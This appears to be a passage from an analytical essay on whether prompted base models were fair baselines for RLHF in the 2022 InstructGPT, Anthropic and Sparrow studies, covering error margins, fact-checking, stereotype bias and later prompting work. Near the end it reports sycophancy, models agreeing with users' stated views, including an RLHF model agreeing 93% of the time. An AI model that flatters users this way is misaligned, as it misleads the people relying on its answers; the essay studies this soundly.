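The paper describes the margins as 90% confidence intervals, but they are too narrow. Sparrow's result comes from 220 replies, which gives

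√(0.78 × 0.22 / 220) ≈ 0.028

That matches the margin in the table, so the table reports single standard errors. A 90% interval would be 1.645 times as wide, or ±4.6 percentage points for Sparrow.

*Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot* compares Sparrow's 78% with the 61% of the DPC that always searched, a difference of 17 points. But DPC@8 reached 71% with the same weights, so only the remaining seven points can be credited to training the assistant, with a 90% interval of about one to 13 points. Sparrow led SFT@8 by only two points, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning improved on imitation here.

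Generating more candidates had a clearer effect. The SFT model's score rose from 57% with one candidate reply to 76% with eight, and the RL models' score rose from 68% with two to 78% with eight. With only two candidates, RL did not beat prompting on this measure, since the DPC that chose whether to search scored 70%.

When DPC chose for itself whether to search, it showed evidence for only 70% of the replies that needed it. It may have searched mainly when the question was easy to look up, which would raise its score on the replies that came with evidence. Reranking hardly changed how well DPC's evidence supported its answers, but it raised the evidence rate to 88%. RL@2 reached a similar 87%. In both cases, reward models decided whether to search, replacing DPC's comparison of two labels.

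Sparrow's product of the two rates was about three points higher than DPC@8's, a gap smaller than its standard error. SFT@8 scored slightly higher than both. This measure is harsh on Sparrow because it counts every reply without evidence as a failure. In 51% of the cases where raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, the raters changed their minds after reading the reply. In some of the others, Sparrow had rightly declined a medical question or found only poor search results. Overall, Sparrow agreed with raters about whether to show evidence in roughly 90% of 631 replies.

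People's preferences also depended on more than the quality of the evidence. The researchers compared GopherCite, DeepMind's earlier and larger system for answering single questions, with a version of Sparrow that always ran a search. Raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers and 54% of Sparrow's to be supported and plausible, a gap well within the margin of error for 121 questions each. Yet people preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

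### Correctness and trust

A supported answer can still be false, because raters compared it only with the fragment of text Sparrow had found, and nobody checked whether the source was reliable. Some of the researchers therefore fact-checked 200 ordinary conversations about facts, half with Sparrow and half with the DPC that never searched. They left out small talk and claims they were unsure about. The people who had the conversations also rated how trustworthy they found the assistant.

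| Rating | DPC, never search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 63% ± 4.5 | 82% ± 3.2 |
| True | 44% ± 4.6 | 63% ± 4.0 |
| Trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% ± 6.4 | 69% ± 6.3 |
| Very trustworthy | 23% ± 5.4 | 34% ± 6.5 |

The gain in correctness is 19 points on either definition, too large to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of it came from human feedback, because Sparrow could use Google and choose from eight replies, while this DPC had to answer from memory with its first attempt. DPC@8 would have been a better comparison, but the researchers did not include it. The fact-checkers had also helped to build Sparrow, and they could tell which assistant they were judging whenever a reply came with evidence.

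The result on trust is weaker. With at most 100 ratings of each assistant, the margins are too small to be 90% intervals and again look like standard errors. If they are, the 15-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors. Participants could also see quoted sources beside many of Sparrow's replies, which may have raised their trust whether or not the reply was correct.

The researchers stressed that these were ordinary questions and that anyone looking for false answers from Sparrow could easily find them.

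### Stereotypes

Rules can catch a bad reply but not a pattern that appears only across many replies. An assistant might never insult women scientists, for example, and still rarely mention them when people ask about notable scientists. To look for such patterns, Glaese and colleagues compared DPC with the RL model on three sets of questions. If a model gives R answers that reinforce a stereotype and C answers that challenge one, its bias score is

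s = (R − C) / (R + C)

A score of 1 means that every such answer reinforces a stereotype, and 0 means an even balance.

On Winogender, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, the score rose from 0.06 for DPC to 0.10 after RL. This means the share of answers that reinforced stereotypes went up only slightly, from 53% to 55%. RL made little difference on the harder questions in Winobias, a similar test. Both models were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, a far larger bias than either showed on Winogender.

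The most informative result comes from BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, one might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful, when the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "I don't know". The bias score for these questions is multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that answers "I don't know" gets a score near zero.

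On the ambiguous questions, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It rose in 10 of the 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. The researchers found that much of the change came from the RL model saying "I don't know" less often. Suppose a model wrongly guesses an answer to 20% of ambiguous questions, and those guesses have a bias of 0.25. Its score is 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05. If it guesses on 40% of them instead, the score doubles to 0.10, although the guesses are no more biased.

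Human preferences could plausibly produce this change, because raters usually favour replies that answer an ordinary question. Answering readily makes an assistant more useful on factual questions, but it also leads the assistant to guess about people when it has no information. The rule against stereotypes did not prevent this, and it was one of the five rules on which training did not make Sparrow more resistant to probing.

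## Were the prompted models a fair baseline for RLHF?

The prompted models were fair baselines for measuring what RLHF added to a quick prompt, but too weak to show what it added to the best possible prompt, because none of the three laboratories searched hard for one. In later experiments, better prompts closed between a third and all of the gap between plain and trained models. But those experiments used newer base models, and some of the prompts imitated assistants already trained with human feedback.

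### What a fair comparison needs

The prompted and RLHF-trained assistants should start from the same base model, or researchers could mistake a difference in knowledge for an effect of training. They should also put similar effort into the prompt and the training. Similar effort is hard to define, since an hour of writing and a month of data collection have no common unit, but it at least means trying more than a handful of prompts.

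Both assistants should get the same number of attempts at each reply and sampling settings that suit them, which may differ. Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral 7B at different temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, and with different cutoffs for nucleus sampling. The trained version scored about the same with every combination. The prompted base model also did well, except at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. DeepMind sampled from all its assistants at a temperature of 1 but with a cutoff of 0.8, so its prompted model probably avoided the worst of this effect.

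The judges must also be able to tell a better reply from a worse one. Suppose that a careful judge would prefer the trained model in a share p of comparisons, but that the actual judges choose at random in a share c of them. The trained model's measured win rate is then

(1 − c) × p + c/2

If careful judges prefer the RLHF model 80% of the time, but 40% of all judgments are random, the measured preference rate is 68%, and the model's lead over the prompted baseline shrinks from 241 Elo points to 131. Careless judges therefore make the baseline look better than it is. Tastes that the judges share can bias the result toward either model.

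### How the three comparisons measure up

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Yes, GPT-3 | Yes, Anthropic's own models up to 52B | Yes, Chinchilla |
| Work on the prompt | Two people, an hour each, best of four prompts | Two people, informally, before any tests existed | Revised during the project after failures |
| Human data for training | Demonstrations for 13,000 requests, rankings for 33,000 | About 160,000 choices | More than 14,000 annotated conversations |
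| Attempts per reply | One each | One each in the main comparison | Eight for Sparrow, usually one for DPC |
| Test inputs | Requests written for InstructGPT | Workers' own conversations | Half from people questioning Sparrow |
| Judges | Screened contractors who agreed with each other 73% of the time | Crowd workers who agreed with researchers 63% of the time | Paid raters choosing among three replies |

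A weakness of OpenAI's comparison was that it used requests customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues also ran a test with requests written for GPT-3, but they left the prompted GPT-3 out of it, so nobody measured how much the choice of requests hurt that model. The effect may have been small, since the prompt was meant to make GPT-3 follow instructions like the ones InstructGPT customers wrote.

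In other respects OpenAI treated its baselines evenly. It used scores from its preference model to choose the prompt, the final SFT model and the versions of GPT-3 trained on public task collections. It also checked whether the preference model had merely learned the tastes of particular contractors, by dividing the contractors into five groups and training preference models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so InstructGPT's lead owed little to the tastes of individual contractors.

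Anthropic did the least to improve its prompt. Askell and colleagues wrote that they had not carefully designed the prompt or optimised it for the evaluations. The workers who judged Anthropic's models were also weak judges, and in 2021 they barely distinguished the 52B model from one a quarter of its size. If the workers were merely careless, Anthropic's later comparisons understated RLHF's lead over prompting.

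DeepMind took more care over its prompt but gave some assistants more attempts at each reply than others. Glaese and colleagues gave Sparrow and DPC the same prompt, so a better one might have improved both without necessarily narrowing the gap. DeepMind's fairest comparison left out search and reranking, so each model had a single attempt. People still clearly preferred the replies of the model trained with both rewards.

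### The case that the baselines were too weak

Four prompts are very few. If prompt quality followed a normal distribution, the best of four would on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 100 about two and a half. Zhao and colleagues later started from a prompt with three examples, tried 100 candidates for a fourth, kept the best, and repeated the process for a fifth and sixth. This raised the base model Llama 3.1 8B's first-question score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the developers' fine-tuned version, which scored 8.27.

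Part of that gain came from fitting the prompt to the test, because the researchers chose the examples by their MT-Bench scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark, the chosen examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%. The first added example raised Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 8.22% to 7.53%. OpenAI had avoided this problem by using a separate set of requests to choose its prompt.

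The prompts of 2021 also lacked examples of the behaviour that some tests measured. The HHH prompt contains no refusal of a dangerous request, yet Anthropic used it as the baseline when people attacked its models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues added such a refusal to the prompt, and Llama 2's safety grades rose sharply. Half of their 200 safety questions came from Anthropic's collection of attacks. Some of RLHF's apparent advantage in safety may therefore have come from this omission. But the questions were fixed, so the test was probably easier than a conversation with an attacker.

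The style of the sample replies matters too. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B ordinary examples with short, plain answers, it averaged 3.18 out of 5 and wrote 87 words per reply. Their own prompt, URIAL, used three restyled examples that opened in a friendly way, listed the main points in detail and closed with a summary. With these, the model averaged 4.33 and wrote 200 words. DeepMind's prompts mostly showed replies of one or two sentences. A prompted model that copied them would have looked terse beside an assistant trained on people's preferences, even if both had the same knowledge.

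### The case that they were good enough

Askell and colleagues wanted a simple method to compare with more expensive ones, and they expected prompting to fall short. The laboratories did not set out to find the limit of prompting. A prompt that takes an hour to write is a sensible baseline for such a comparison, because a customer with access to GPT-3 could have written it. If RLHF had not beaten that prompt, there would have been little reason to pay for human feedback.

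Putting equal effort into both methods would also have removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Training can use tens of thousands of human judgements, far more than fit in a prompt. This is one of the main advantages of changing the weights, and a comparison that limited both methods to fourteen examples would have hidden it.

OpenAI's prompt raised GPT-3's score by about 145 Elo points, and InstructGPT was still about 156 points ahead of the prompted model. A better prompt would have had to more than double that gain to draw level, which is possible but would take more than a slight rewording. I therefore trust the direction of the 2022 results, but I treat the measured leads as leads over particular prompts.

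### Stronger prompts since 2023

Lin and colleagues made the boldest claim for prompting. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, the base model Mistral 7B prompted with URIAL averaged 4.63 out of 5, against 4.44 for the version its developers had fine-tuned. Llama 2 70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. The prompted Llama 2 7B scored lower than its trained counterpart, at 4.33 against 4.47.

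To explain these results, they measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a fine-tuned model write a reply, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of it, given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 examples, the base model ranked the fine-tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of a warning or refusal. The researchers took this to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its original training and that later training mainly teaches it a style of answering.

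The measurement understates the difference between the base and trained models, because at every point the base model continued words that the trained model had already chosen. A few tokens can decide whether a reply helps or refuses. A base model given "Thank you for asking! The" is likely to answer the question, but it seldom writes that opening itself.

URIAL is also hard to apply to 2022 because Lin and colleagues modelled their examples on replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They suggested that those models used lists so often because people had rewarded them for it. The prompt therefore passed on some of the results of human feedback. OpenAI's researchers had no such assistant to copy when they spent their hour prompting GPT-3.

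Zhao and colleagues concluded that URIAL usually falls short of full training, but the two papers disagree less about Mistral 7B than they first appear to. Zhao and colleagues found that the first version of Mistral 7B, prompted with URIAL, beat its fine-tuned counterpart on first questions, by 7.49 to 7.31. After follow-up questions, the fine-tuned model was ahead on average, by 6.85 to 6.67. For the second version, the fine-tuned model was well ahead on first questions, by 8.06 to 6.99. *RIDE* (2025), which describes a way of choosing and restyling examples, reports that a prompted base model beat its trained counterpart on three datasets, again using the first version of Mistral 7B. These results may have more to do with how the developers fine-tuned that version than with prompting in general.

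In the experiment that comes closest to equal effort, Zhao and colleagues took the same example questions and answers and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. For Mistral 7B, the two methods scored almost identically on first questions with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning scored higher for both models, although none of the examples included a follow-up. With little data, then, a prompt can compete with supervised fine-tuning, but the experiment did not include RLHF.

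Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a base model can produce the same replies as its trained version. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and measured similarity by shared words:

similarity = words in both replies / words in either reply

For each question, the researchers drew five replies from the base model and looked for any similar to the trained model's reply. They removed common words and word endings, then measured how many of the different words in two replies appeared in both. For example, if one reply to a question about colds contains "rest", "fluids" and "paracetamol", and another contains "rest", "fluids", "tea" and "steam", they share two of five different words, for a similarity of 0.4.

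With the best prompt, the Llama 2 base model's replies to 50 open-ended questions had a similarity of 0.33 to the trained model's. Two replies from the trained model had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. On 434 controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Prompting could therefore largely get the base model to reply as the trained model did.

But that prompt included GPT-4's summary of the trained model's own answer to the question. Such a prompt can't serve as a baseline, because the trained model has to answer first. The experiment shows that the base model can write the reply once it has been told roughly what to say, but not that it would have chosen that content unaided. With the ordinary URIAL prompt, the trained model stayed ahead on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement.

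*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found a similar gap in Basque, a language with relatively little training text. Prompting with URIAL brought a model adapted to Basque most of the way to the performance of its trained version. The prompted model scored 4.89 for keeping to the right language and the trained one scored 4.93, so the remaining difference was mostly in the content of the replies.

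The table below gives the share of the gap between the plain and trained models that the prompt closed:

(prompted − plain) / (trained − plain)

| Test | Base model | Plain | Prompted | Trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, average grade | Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 91% |
| Lin and colleagues, average grade | Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 105% |
| Zhao and colleagues, first question | Mistral 7B, second version | 6.52 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 31% |
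| Zhao and colleagues, first question | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.25 | 6.95 | 8.27 | 35% |
| Same, after the search for examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.25 | 7.81 | 8.27 | 77% |
| Lake and colleagues, helpfulness, controversial questions | Llama 2 7B | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 70% |
| Lake and colleagues, helpfulness, open-ended questions | Llama 2 7B | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 | 68% |
| *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, average grade | Basque model | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64% |

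These shares come from different grading scales, so they can't be compared directly with the 48% of the Elo gap that OpenAI's prompt closed. They also depend on how well the plain model performs. Zhao and colleagues chose sampling settings that suited the plain model, which left less room for the prompt to improve it.

The results conflict most clearly for Llama 2 7B. Lin and colleagues graded the prompted model as more helpful than the trained one, by 4.22 to 4.10, while Lake and colleagues found the trained model well ahead with the same prompt and grading instructions. The two tests used different questions, and only Lin and colleagues gave the trained model its developers' recommended instructions. Length may also matter, because the trained model wrote about twice as many words as the prompted one in Lake and colleagues' later test, and graders often reward detail.

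Later evidence suggests that a better prompt could have noticeably narrowed the gap with RLHF in 2022, especially on single questions. There is less evidence that a prompt would have closed the gap in long conversations, where Anthropic and DeepMind tested their assistants. Lin and colleagues advised against treating URIAL as a universal replacement for SFT and RLHF, since tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need training.

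### Why the experiment is hard to repeat

The obvious test would be to give the 2022 base models a better prompt and compare them with the original RLHF models. Outsiders can't do this because Anthropic and DeepMind never released the weights. They have to use newer base models, which were trained on a lot of text that the old ones weren't, including conversations with assistants and articles about how assistants behave.

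The training text of OpenAI's base model davinci-002 contains relatively little output from other models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares the model to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. However, almost all the later tests of prompting used Llama or Mistral.

Assistant transcripts in newer models' training data probably make prompting look stronger than it was in 2021. A base model trained on thousands of these transcripts needs only a hint to continue in the same style, whereas Gopher had to infer the character from human writing and a short prompt. Exposure to such transcripts may be one reason Mistral 7B did fairly well on MT-Bench without any examples, though careful sampling also helped.

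The existing results are mixed. Added text made a difference in the experiments with Olmo 3 and in those of Tice and colleagues, but not in the *Who Put the I in AI?* study of chatbot-style denials. None of these studies tested how much such text helps an assistant prompt.

Trained models have also changed, which makes it even harder to infer from newer models how the two methods compared in 2021–2022. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the prompted model's first-question score rose by 1.09 points and the trained model's by 1.15, so the gap between them barely changed.

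Using an older base model such as davinci-002 would avoid most of the contamination from assistant transcripts in newer training text. A more thorough test would train two base models that differ only in whether their training text includes such transcripts, give both the HHH prompt, and compare each with an RLHF model made from the same weights. The change in the gap between prompted and RLHF models would show how much the transcripts improve the prompted model relative to the RLHF one.

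### The risk of relying on one prompt

Even with the right base model, results from a single prompt can be misleading. This problem came up in discussion of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an Anthropic paper that used language models to write tests for other language models. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In it, a person states a view about research on language processing and then asks whether the assistant agrees with a related claim. Anthropic's large base models strongly favoured the answer that matched the person's view, even before any RLHF.

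The summary of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* described this sort of result as behaviour of the base model. Critics objected that a base model can play many characters, and that the researchers had tested only one way of asking for them. One of the researchers partly agreed, explaining that the prompt was little more than the labels "Human" and "Assistant", so it left open what kind of assistant was speaking. The results showed how often assistants produced by this one prompt behaved in a certain way, and he accepted that the paper should have mentioned the prompt alongside the model.

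The objection can be written as a formula. If z stands for a possible character, then

P(behaviour | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(behaviour | z)

Suppose a base model can simulate two kinds of assistant, a flatterer who agrees with the user 90% of the time and an independent one who agrees 50% of the time. If a bare prompt produces the flatterer in 60% of cases, the model agrees with the user 74% of the time. If a prompt that describes a frank assistant reduces the flatterer's share to 10%, agreement falls to 54%. The weights are the same in both cases, so the base model has no single rate of sycophancy independent of the prompt.

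A follow-up post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reports little or no sycophancy when the same kind of test was run on OpenAI's base models. In an early check on a few hundred questions, the large base model davinci agreed with the user 49% of the time and the smaller curie 48%. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, agreed 93% of the time. In a later run, changing the wording just before the answer moved davinci's rate by only three percentage points. Model family therefore seems to have mattered more than that detail of the prompt, and Anthropic's finding may not hold for base models in general. The tests did not include prompts that describe different characters, so they do not answer the original objection.

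The same caution applies to the baselines of 2022. OpenAI compared four prompts but had people judge only the best one, and Anthropic and DeepMind each relied mainly on one family of prompts. Their margins of error reflect the limited number of ratings, but not how much the results would have changed with another prompt.

Later tests suggest that changing the prompt could affect a model's score a little or a lot, depending on which part changes. When Lin and colleagues replaced their three examples with three others in the same style, Mistral 7B's average grade moved from 4.63 to 4.64. Zhao and colleagues removed URIAL's written rules and kept the examples, which also made little difference. But when they took six good examples and paired each question with the answer to another, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples. Testing several prompts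 that differed in style and content, and reporting the spread of scores, would have shown how much the 2022 baselines depended on the prompt.
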